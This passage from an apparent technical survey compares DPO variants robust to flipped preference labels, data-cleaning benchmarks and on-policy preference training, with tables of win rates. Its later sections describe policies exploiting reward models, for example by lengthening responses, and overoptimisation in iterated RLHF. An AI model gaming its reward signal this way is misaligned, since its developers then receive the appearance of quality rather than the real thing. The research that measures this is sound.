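DPO-COV's error bound shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithms, if the total corruption over all n pairs grows no faster than log n. If labels flip at a constant rate, the total grows in proportion to n and the bound stops shrinking. The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R and that λ is at least σ(R). No margin z can then fall below −R, so σ(−z) never exceeds λ and the cap never takes effect. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish whether the noise term helps.

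The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs with their original labels, and measured length-corrected win rates against a GPT-4 model. DPO scored 6.3%, the noise term alone (λ = 0.1) 7.0%, the length penalty alone 7.3%, the imitation loss alone 5.5% and the full method 7.6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Winsorized DPO (2026) limits the influence of outlying pairs. It is named after winsorizing, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit. It has since been renamed *CompassDPO* (2026) and is now presented as a method for safety training. It uses DPO's implicit reward margin, rather than a separate reward model, to limit how much unreliable comparisons distort each batch.

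### Weighting tokens instead of whole responses

A rejected answer can contain correct steps and a preferred one can contain a mistake, so *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights each token position separately. According to its theory, the weight should be low where the label is likely to be flipped and the position would change the model a lot.

A developer can't observe the flip probability, and computing the effect on the model for every token is expensive. PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them. At each position t, it takes the percentile rank F⁻ of the rejected response's token and F⁺ of the preferred response's token, and sets the weight to

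1.5 · exp(−0.3(F⁻ − F⁺)).

A token in the rejected response lowers the weight if its probability under the model is much higher than its counterpart's. Over 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity in the theory, so it explains about a fifth of the variation in that quantity.

The theory also shows when lowering a pair's weight can do harm. With random flips, the proof that reweighting reduces gradient bias requires ε to exceed the average of σ(−z). That average is one half at the start of training, so the condition fails for every ε below one half, and lowering a pair's weight removes more good signal than noise. The condition can hold later, once the model separates most clean pairs. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, reweighting does not help.

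Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in two datasets, AlpacaFarm and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, and retrained earlier methods under the same conditions. SamS, the strongest competitor overall, chooses which pairs to train on as training proceeds. The figures are win rates judged by a GPT model.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaFarm | HH-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
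| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% | 56.8% |
| IPO | 57.4% | 46.7% | 57.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.5% | 46.9% | 61.8% |
| rDPO | 62.1% | 50.4% | 62.6% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.6% | 52.5% | 63.5% |
| β-DPO | 63.2% | 50.2% | 64.3% |
| SamS | 64.8% | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% | 67.6% |

It isn't clear how much of PORT's lead comes from telling good tokens from bad ones. Rank differences lie between −1 and 1, so the weights range only from 1.1 to 2.0. If they were all 1.5, the method would be ordinary DPO with β raised by half. Running DPO at that higher β would show how much of the gain comes from the scaling alone. On HH-RLHF, PORT's lead over DPO was already 9.2 points with 20% of labels flipped and grew only to 12.5 with 40% flipped, which also suggests that part of the gain has little to do with noise.

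Another token-level method, *TLRS-DPO* (2026), restricts its penalty to tokens that it scores as high-risk. Its noise test used 20% random flips.

### What happens if ε is wrong

Conservative DPO, rDPO and the noisy-label likelihood need a value for ε. A purely symmetric loss has no setting for the amount of noise. The remaining methods replace ε with a setting such as α, T or λ, which the developer still has to tune.

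With plenty of labels, rDPO with an assumed flip rate of ε′ multiplies each true preference's distance from 50% by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′), where ε is the true flip rate. If the true rate is 0.3 and the assumed rate is 0.1, a 60% preference becomes 55%. If the true rate is 0.1 and the assumed rate is 0.3, it becomes 70%, and every true preference of 75% or more gets an unlimited margin. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, and it is easy to do. For HH-RLHF, using the 37% disagreement rate as the flip rate when 25% of labels are wrong would nearly double each preference's distance from 50%.

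Overestimating the rate of wrong labels, ε, does less harm in conservative DPO. Its target margin falls from 2.2 at ε = 0.1 to 0.85 at 0.3 and 0.41 at 0.4, so an overestimate mostly makes the model learn too little. At ε = 0.5, the model learns nothing.

### Clean data and natural noise

The most useful comparison comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested five methods on two models and three datasets, with and without added flips. These are the average differences from DPO's win rate over the six settings, in percentage points:

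| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPO | −1.1 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Conservative DPO | −5.4 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| rDPO | −1.9 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| ROPO, full method | +9.6 | +14.8 | +17.7 |

rDPO was worse than DPO in all six settings without added flips, better in three at 20% and better in all six at 40%. So on these datasets its advantage under artificial flips did not carry over to natural labels, in contrast to its result on HH-RLHF. A single setting accounts for much of conservative DPO's deficit. In the PORT experiments the same loss beat DPO every time, so its results probably depend on tuning and implementation at least as much as on the idea.

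ROPO improved results even when no labels were deliberately flipped, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original datasets contain a lot of noise. But the full method also replaces dropped pairs with new ones, in which it marks one of the original responses as better than a new response from the model. Its largest gains were on summaries, where it beat DPO by 16 and 22 points. That evaluation compares the model's summaries with preferred summaries from the same dataset, so the extra pairs may simply teach the model to write more like those summaries. Used alone, the loss performed slightly worse than DPO on the original labels.

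*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that learns a weight for each comparison. With 10–30% of labels flipped, it beat DPO trained on clean labels. Protection against the added flips can't explain that whole advantage. Noise in the supposedly clean labels might explain the rest, but so might a different effective β or more regularization.

The PORT experiments also tested noise that more closely resembles genuine uncertainty, with flips more likely when the two responses are close in quality. The methods still beat DPO, but by less than the tests with random flips had suggested. At the same 40% noise level, the lead over DPO fell from 8.4 to 5.0 points for Dr. DPO, from 6.7 to 3.5 for SamS and from 12.5 to 9.0 for PORT.

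Errors that follow a pattern are even harder to handle. In the earlier example of a judge that always picks the longer answer, that answer wins 52% of comparisons even though most people prefer the shorter one. With ε = 0.2, conservative DPO fits a 51% preference for the longer answer and rDPO fits 53%. The sigmoid loss, which doesn't require an estimate of the noise, fits a 100% preference for it.

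## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Robust losses apply the same rule to every pair. Other methods estimate which labels are wrong, then give them less weight, reverse them or delete them. These methods need additional evidence about each label. The easiest evidence to obtain is the output of the model being trained, but that model may already have learned the errors it is meant to detect.

### RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be right

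A statistical method from 1979 estimates how reliable several observers are without knowing the right answers. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted it to preference tuning, and their paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Each annotator has a reliability, 1 − ε, and training repeats four steps:

1. Take the model's current probability for the recorded preference, p = σ(z).
2. Compute the posterior probability that the label is right: w = p(1 − ε) / (p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε).
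3. Train on the pair in both directions, with the loss wL(z) + (1 − w)L(−z), where L is the DPO loss.
4. Move the annotator's reliability toward the average w of their labels.

Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to the response that the label rejects, and ε = 0.2. Then p = 0.1 and w = 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31, so the label is probably wrong. DPO would push the model toward the label with strength 0.9. RE-PO combines pushes toward and away from the label, leaving a net push toward it of w − p = 0.21.

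RE-PO's update for DPO still pushes the model towards the recorded label whenever the label error rate ε is below one half, because w is then always larger than p. Here w is the estimated probability that the label is correct, and p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. The model therefore ends up rejecting a wrong label only if other pairs outweigh it. The update is exactly the gradient of the noisy-label likelihood, but RE-PO also estimates ε, separately for each annotator if the dataset records who labelled what.

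Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match the true preference probabilities. This is a strong assumption, since such a model would need no further training. In a small test with artificially flipped labels, the estimates closely tracked the true values.

In the main experiments, the team flipped no labels and used one reliability for the whole dataset. RE-PO raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.3 to 7.0 points across all four losses and both models tested. The largest gain, for DPO on Mistral-7B, depends on tuning; with other starting reliabilities and update speeds, the gain was only 1.6 to 4.9 points. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO beat DPO by 3.0 points on Mistral-7B and 4.4 on Llama-3-8B.

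Some of the labels to which it gives a low posterior do look wrong. One, with a posterior of 0.037, came from a task that asked only for a category number. The response labeled better gave the right number and then made up a series of further problems, while the other gave the number and a short explanation.

### PLC-DPO adds a third category for ties

RE-PO has to treat every label as right or wrong. In PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues also allow for ties, meaning pairs that carry no clear preference. They standardize each scaled margin, s = (z − running mean)/(running standard deviation), and weight the three possibilities in proportion to

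- exp(s/0.55) for a right label
- exp(−s/0.55) for a reversed label
- exp(−|s|/1.15) for a tie.

These formulas leave out fixed starting weights. If those weights are equal, a pair one standard deviation below average counts as 91% reversed, 6% tied and 2% right. The method uses these percentages to weight the reversed DPO loss, a loss that pulls the margin toward zero, and the DPO loss, respectively. It then blends this mixture with ordinary DPO, except during the first 7% of training, which uses DPO alone.

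Because s is relative, PLC-DPO can treat a label as reversed even when the model ranks the pair the same way as the label. If the average z is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, a pair at z = 1 is one standard deviation below average, and training pushes its margin down. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from limiting margins in general.

Cho and colleagues compared it with other robust methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The figures are average win rates against DPO trained on the same data, with a reward model as the judge.

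| Method | UltraFeedback | HH Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO comes from two of the four datasets, and RE-PO's earlier advantage disappears. But when 30% of the labels were flipped at random, PLC-DPO also clearly beat DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, with win rates of 72.3% and 69.5%.

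How well the method finds wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled. With 20% random flips, a flipped pair had a 73% chance of getting a higher "reversed" weight than an unflipped one, compared with 50% for guessing. When the flips fell on hard pairs, that chance was only 29% at a 5% flip rate and 59% at a 30% flip rate. Natural errors among the unflipped pairs could pull these figures toward 50%, but they don't explain why the 29% figure is below it.

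Ties are also hard to detect. When Cho and colleagues tested a trained model on pairs with equal scores, it assigned average weights of 0.09 to a tie, 0.19 to a reversed label and 0.71 to a correct label. Removing the tie category lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points in one set of tests, while removing the reversed category lowered it by 7.4.

### Predicting flips from the content of a pair

Xu and colleagues, whose experiments showed how badly DPO can fail when label flips depend on content, proposed a remedy called FA-DPO. It also uses the noisy-label likelihood, but gives each pair its own flip probability ε. A logistic regression predicts ε from response length, the model's log-probabilities and its implicit rewards.

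For the earlier pair with p = 0.1, the push toward the recorded label is 0.21 at ε = 0.2, the same as in RE-PO. It falls to zero at ε = 0.5 and becomes −0.07 at ε = 0.8, so this method can reverse a label.

Training alternates between the flip predictor and the language model, after a warm-up that gives the predictor a head start. Without the warm-up, accuracy on HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped was 77–85%, compared with 97–99% with it. At 40% flips, the results were:

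| Model and dataset | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Accuracy, best other method | Win rate, FA-DPO | Win rate, best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 98.8% | 62.0% | 78.6% | 54.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 70.8% | 54.1% | 69.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 78.9% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 78.5% | 64.4% | 59.0% | 45.0% |

These gains are large, but the test favors the method because Xu and colleagues flipped labels using a logistic model on the same kinds of features the method uses. They did, however, give their predictor only length. On UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO had the highest accuracy, but its win rate was about the same as DPO's.

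The features also stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the predictor can learn that errors are common when lengths differ a lot, but not that they always favour the longer answer. If a judge's errors did always favour the longer answer, the predictor would still rate labels that picked the shorter answer as equally likely to be wrong.

### Cleaning before training

A developer can also clean the data before training, using judges that have never seen it. Yeh and Li built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 ways of doing this on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred responses, ran one epoch of DPO, and scored the outputs with a reward model that had no part in the cleaning. Four of the approaches were:

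- **Judge:** GPT-4o scores both responses, and a label is suspect if the rejected one scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** eight models trained on the dataset itself score each pair, and the pairs with the smallest average gaps are suspect.
- **Majority vote:** a label is suspect if more than half of six public reward models disagree with it.
- **Perplexity gap:** a language model measures how much the prompt helps to predict each response, and compares the two.

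For each approach, Yeh and Li tried both removing the suspect pairs and flipping their labels. The table gives average rewards.

| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
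| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Perplexity gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Perplexity gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing suspect pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons, counting those that used a version requiring all six reward models to disagree with the label. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the suspect HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping a label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the suspect labels were right.

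Of these approaches, only removal by majority vote beat no cleaning on all four datasets. It also raised the reward in 26 of 28 tests with other preference losses, including IPO and rDPO, so cleaning can help even when the loss is already robust. Scoring the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF took under six hours on four GPUs. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of the data when a method needs a fixed share. On UltraFeedback, though, filtering by reward gap lowered the reward at every share they tried, and removing more data lowered it further.

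Individual results in this benchmark call for caution because they may vary widely from run to run. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, yet majority voting, which removes those pairs and more, raised it to 8.48.

Cleaning also shortens training, because one epoch on fewer pairs means fewer steps. One method kept only about 6,000 prompts with complex requests, without checking any labels, and training on them still scored 0.7 points higher than training on the full HH-RLHF dataset. That run took roughly 94 DPO steps instead of 2,500, so part of the gain may have come from stopping early. Training on a random subset of the same size would separate the effect of choosing complex prompts from that of shorter training, but the benchmark doesn't include this comparison. *MACPO* (2024) made such a comparison with weaker models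 labelling data for a stronger one, and found that replacing perplexity filtering with random sampling lowered both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Flipping did help in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. One of the judges was a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, which probably made the corrections more accurate. In addition, the model being trained was a reward model, which only has to rank responses, whereas in PrefCleanBench flipping a label also changed which response the policy learned to imitate.

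### Repeat labels or new pairs

Developers can instead pay people for second opinions, but the same money would also buy labels for new pairs. With random errors, the better choice depends on the cost of preparing a new pair. Three labels per pair, combined by majority vote, are a better buy than single labels on more pairs if preparing a pair costs more than

- 4.1 times as much as a label at ε = 0.1
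- 1.2 times as much at ε = 0.25
- 0.7 times as much at ε = 0.4.

Sampling two responses from a model costs very little, so labeling new pairs is usually better than relabeling old ones. Repeat labels make more sense when experts have to write the prompts. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic chose a broader dataset over a smaller, more carefully checked one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes the company's hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a comparable return.

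Repeat labels are more useful on suspect pairs. In the earlier example, the label had a 31% chance of being right. A second annotator with the same error rate would lower that chance to 10% by contradicting the label, or raise it to 64% by confirming it. If the model had instead agreed with the label with 90% confidence, the chance would have started at 97%, and a contradiction would have lowered it only to 90%.

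The choice of new pairs to label also matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that on a tight budget, a method that picks informative comparisons produced more diverse and higher-quality annotations. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends labelling pairs with small predicted reward gaps. But that study used a model in place of human annotators and assumed every pair takes the same effort to label, although people find close pairs harder.

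Spending money on guidelines and tools for annotators may also be worthwhile. When Liu and colleagues' annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checking improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants, it improved the model by 3.2 points.

### When a model confirms its own mistakes

Methods that use the model's own predictions to judge labels are circular. In the RE-PO example with p = 0.1, if no other pair affects this one and the model fits its training target fully in each round, the model's probability for the wrong label rises from 0.10 to 0.31, then 0.64, 0.88 and 0.97. The method then assigns a probability close to 1 that the wrong label is correct.

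Early in training, other examples prevent this. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measured the effect in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using the majority answer as the label. In one model's first training batch, 76 prompts had wrong labels, but the update still improved the expected true reward on 82% of them. The other prompts influenced the update's direction about ten times as much as a prompt's own wrong label did.

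Training for only one epoch also helps, as Cho and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both did. The model then evaluates each pair before training on it. In a second epoch, it may have memorized a wrong label, and its prediction would then match that label. To check whether early mistakes were reinforcing themselves, Cho and colleagues extended the DPO-only phase from 7% to 30% of training. Detection of random flips did not change, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%.

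A model trained on a different part of the dataset can't have memorized the label it is checking, but it can learn the same systematic errors. If many labels come from a judge that always picks the longer answer, the model may learn to prefer length too. It would then flag correct labels that favour shorter answers, and cleaning the dataset would strengthen the bias.

Outside judges avoid this only if their biases differ from those in the data and from one another. Yeh and Li chose their six voting models from the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models shared a base model or had very similar training data. The six votes may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. In another test by Liu and colleagues, filtering by language models alone improved a reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3.

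Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, their benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels a method misses or how many right ones it removes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that some pairs have no single right label to check against, because annotators differ.

### Minority preferences that look like errors

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer brief ones, and the model has learned this split correctly. RE-PO starts an annotator who always picks the brief answer at a reliability of 0.9. If each update used the full average, that reliability would fall to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and then 0.03. Once it is below 0.5, the method trains against the annotator's choices, even though they are sincere and consistent. The smaller updates used in practice slow this decline but don't prevent it.

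Filtering has a similar effect. Deleting half of the labels that favour brief answers turns the 80/20 split into 89/11 and raises the fitted reward gap from 1.39 to 2.08.

On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated a reliability close to 1 for most annotators and much lower values for a minority. Cao and colleagues describe the minority as noisy and note that the pattern persists across starting values and models. But annotators with unusual preferences would produce the same pattern.

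Xu and colleagues separate flipped labels from uncommon preferences in principle. In their model, people first choose according to their real preferences, and outside factors such as distraction then flip some labels. But the flip predictor uses only the final labels, so it can still misclassify an uncommon preference as a flip.

Cho and colleagues say that their weights guide training and don't certify which labels are wrong. Their tie category is meant to keep training from strongly favoring one response when people disagree, but its weight barely changes with disagreement. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous and 0.090 for pairs on which they split. Yeh and Li concede that automatic cleaning may "remove minority viewpoints" and call for fairer methods, but their benchmark doesn't test whether cleaning removes those viewpoints.

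Asking the same annotator about the same pair again later would help distinguish careless labels from unusual but real preferences. Careless annotators would often contradict themselves, while people with an unusual preference would mostly repeat their choice.

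## Collecting new labels on the model's current responses

A fixed dataset becomes less informative as training goes on, because the policy starts to write responses unlike the ones that people compared. Cleaning the old labels doesn't fix this, but a developer can collect new labels on the current policy's responses. If the policy has drifted toward a response that the old data overrated, the new comparisons will probably include that response.

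### The on-policy DPO loop

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun, Lee and Jun analyse the simplest version of this idea, on-policy DPO. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a new batch.
2. A labeller picks the better response.
3. The developer trains the policy with the DPO loss on the new batch, still using the original reference policy π₀.

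The analysis assumes that every policy's log-probabilities relative to π₀ are, before normalization, weighted sums of known features. A policy's error is the distance r between its weights and those of the ideal policy π*. How fast this error shrinks depends on how well the sampled responses cover π*. C(r) is the worst coverage coefficient of any sampling policy within distance r of π*. A coefficient of 10 means that features can have ten times as much variance under π* as in the sampled responses. C(r) is 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds exp(2r).

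After a round with n new labels, the distance is at most about

√(constant · C(r)/n).

If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to π* than the old one was. Its responses then cover π* better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. Kim and co-authors call this the coverage improvement principle.

As an illustration, the table sets the constant to 1 and C(r) to exp(2r), with a starting distance of 3 and 400 labels per round. The last column shows the same bound when π₀ generates all the responses.

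| Round | Total labels | C for this batch | Distance, on-policy | Distance, π₀ only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 403 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 800 | 7.5 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1.3 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1.1 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

Reaching 0.053 with π₀'s responses alone would take about 144,000 labels. The fourth on-policy round adds little because each round trains only on its own 400 labels, which limits the accuracy to about 1/√400, or 0.05. With 40 labels per round, the bound after the first round would be 3.2, worse than the starting point. The theory then doesn't guarantee any progress, and the second batch may be no more informative than the first.

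### How large the advantage is

On-policy DPO needs on the order of C · ln(1/e) labels in total to reach a target error e, where C is the coefficient at the start. On some problems, any method that learns only from comparisons of π₀'s responses needs at least on the order of C/e² labels. At e = 0.1, ln(1/e) is about 2.3 and 1/e² is 100.

The offline lower bound comes from problems in which π* spreads its probability almost evenly over many responses while π₀ nearly always gives the same one. Only about n/C of the n labeled comparisons then involve any given response that is rare under π₀, so the error can't shrink faster than √(C/n).

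The on-policy figure leaves out a term. The full total is of order the larger of C · ln(R/e) and R²/e², where R limits the size of the weights. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and constants ignored, reaching e = 0.1 takes 39,000 labels on-policy and a million offline. Reaching e = 0.01 takes 250,000 on-policy, now set by the R²/e² term, and 100 million offline. On-policy sampling avoids most of the extra labels that poor coverage requires, but once the error is small, halving it still takes four times as many labels.

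The on-policy result assumes that the ideal policy has the specified linear form, that its responses vary in every feature direction, and that the labeller chooses with exactly the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. It also requires every batch to exceed a minimum size proportional to C. With the printed constants, 100 features and βR = 1, that minimum is more than 28 million times C. The theorem explains why fresh data help, but it can't guide the choice of batch size in practice.

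The batches can differ in size. If coverage improves steeply enough as the policy approaches π*, in theory it is better to collect a large first batch, then smaller ones, then a large final batch for precision.

### A two-round design

Kim, Yun and colleagues also describe a method whose label requirement doesn't depend on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, computed before training. This distribution is a G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response.

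Suppose three responses differ in one feature, with values 0, 0.1 and 1, and π₀ almost never gives the third. The reward gap between the first two is a tenth of the gap between the first and third, so estimating the feature's weight equally well by comparing the first two takes about 100 times as many labels. The design would choose the first and third responses half the time each.

Labels on the designed responses make the first round's estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the resulting policy covers π* well. The second round samples from that policy to refine the estimate. With d features, the method needs of order dR²/e² labels, where the error is now weighted by how much each feature varies under π*.

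Computing the design requires solving an optimization problem over all possible responses to every prompt. For text, a developer would have to work from a list of candidate responses, and the guarantee would cover only that list. The paper's experiments don't include this method.

### How the choice of pairs changes the convergence rate

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) counted training steps instead of labels. They assumed a short list of responses with rewards between 0 and 1, a separate adjustable score for each response, and exact gradients, as if labels were unlimited. They measured error as the difference between the true reward gap of two responses and the gap implied by the policy.

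If pairs are sampled uniformly at random, the error after T steps is at most 0.588ᵀ. This convergence is linear, meaning each step removes a constant share of the error. With a mixed sampler that draws pairs with a large implied reward gap more often, the error is at most 0.611 to the power 2ᵀ − 1. This convergence is quadratic, meaning each step roughly squares the error. The bound falls below 0.001 after 14 steps with the uniform sampler and after 4 with the mixed sampler.

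The difference comes from the curve of the logistic function. DPO corrects a pair in proportion to the error in its predicted preference probability, and a given error in the reward gap changes that probability less when the gap is large. Uniform sampling therefore corrects these pairs too slowly. If the sampler picks each pair in inverse proportion to the logistic function's slope at that pair's reward gap, the right learning rate cancels the whole first-order error and leaves only squared terms. A pair with a reward gap of 1 needs only 27% more weight than a tie.

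With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers converge linearly instead of quadratically, and only down to an error floor. If the noise has scale s, the root-mean-square error falls to at most 14s after about log(1/s) steps. The proof requires s to be below 1/576, and Shi and colleagues give no corresponding guarantee for uniform sampling. Averaging the gradient over four times as many labels would halve s, but a better sampler alone doesn't lower the floor. The theorem also assumes that errors average out to zero, which isn't true of labels that flip at a constant rate.

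### Fresh responses in practice

Kim, Yun and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, using a larger reward model to label responses. On-policy DPO improved substantially over five rounds. Ordinary DPO, which made five passes over the first round's pairs, levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. On chat prompts, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%. In both tests the on-policy run received new labels every round, so the results show that new labels worked better than repeated passes over old ones, but not whether the predicted gap appears at equal numbers of labels.

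Shi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which every method generated and labelled responses in each of three rounds. A reward model supplied the labels and also judged these win rates against the starting model:

| Source of responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

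Most of the improvement came from sampling from the current policy. The practical mixed sampler adds pairs in which one response comes from a policy that exaggerates the changes made by training, and the other from a policy halfway between the current policy and the reference. This added 0.9 points on the second set of prompts, which is less than the variation between runs.

The responses can come from a slightly older version of the policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how many training steps passed before the copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that generates responses received the latest weights. A reward model labelled the chat responses, and a program checked the maths answers.

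| Update of the generating model | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | – | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

On chat, updating every 100 steps was too unstable with the settings used. Otherwise, occasional updates gave nearly all the benefit, and they make it possible to generate responses in large batches, which is more efficient.

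### When the judge never changes

On-policy training also makes the policy learn a labeller's mistakes faster. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that if the labeller's preferences differ from the true ones, the policy converges to the labeller's.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured win rates with the same judge that labelled the training pairs. With a weak judge based on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, win rates often exceeded 90%, but average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. With stronger judges, win rates rose less and the models kept more of their abilities.

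A policy can still exploit a good reward model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's preference for length, so the team used a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. Accuracy on Math500 also fell from 47.4% to 35.0% when they trained only on chat prompts. Training on both chat and maths raised it to 57.3%, with a slightly higher chat win rate than training on chat alone. This may be partly because the program that checks maths answers doesn't share the reward model's biases.

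A judge model's scores can also understate the damage. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeated cycles of DPO often amplified a trait, such as a blissful tone, and sentences became repetitive. Average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle, but the judge model's coherence scores showed only a limited drop.

The outcome is better if new labels come from the preferences the developer cares about. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated those preferences with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 prompts, the team trained a new small reward model, and PPO optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed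 positive at high KL, although some overoptimization remained and the gains flattened after three rounds.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. But the fourth round also clearly beat the first when the team kept the training set the same size, using either only the latest labels or a sample from every round. So part of the gain came from which responses had labels, not just from the number of labels.

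### Errors that carry over between rounds

Many iterative methods use the previous round's policy as the new reference. If each round fully optimizes the same reward r, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(K · r/β), the same as after a single round with β divided by K. Three rounds at β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one at 0.033, and any error in r that persists across rounds is amplified as much as the accurate part. On-policy DPO with a fixed π₀ as the reference avoids this accumulation.

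Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested what happens with noisy labels. A reward model labelled a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses in each new round, and the researchers flipped some labels at random. Their remedy is to average the weights of all the policies so far, in learned proportions, and use the result as the next reference. These are win rates against the model before preference training:

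| Labels flipped | Next reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Previous policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| None | Merged policies | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Previous policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | Merged policies | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Previous policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | Merged policies | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

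With 1,000 test prompts, a fall from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance. But on prompts from another dataset, the same model fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is less likely to be chance. Merging helped almost as much without flipped labels as with them, so it probably helps by slowing the policy's drift in general rather than by resisting noise specifically.

Another option is to restart each round from the model before preference training, using the improved reward model. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results this way. When they continued from the previous policy instead, early overoptimization was hard to undo, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. But restarting discards the earlier optimization, which limits how far the policy can eventually be optimized.

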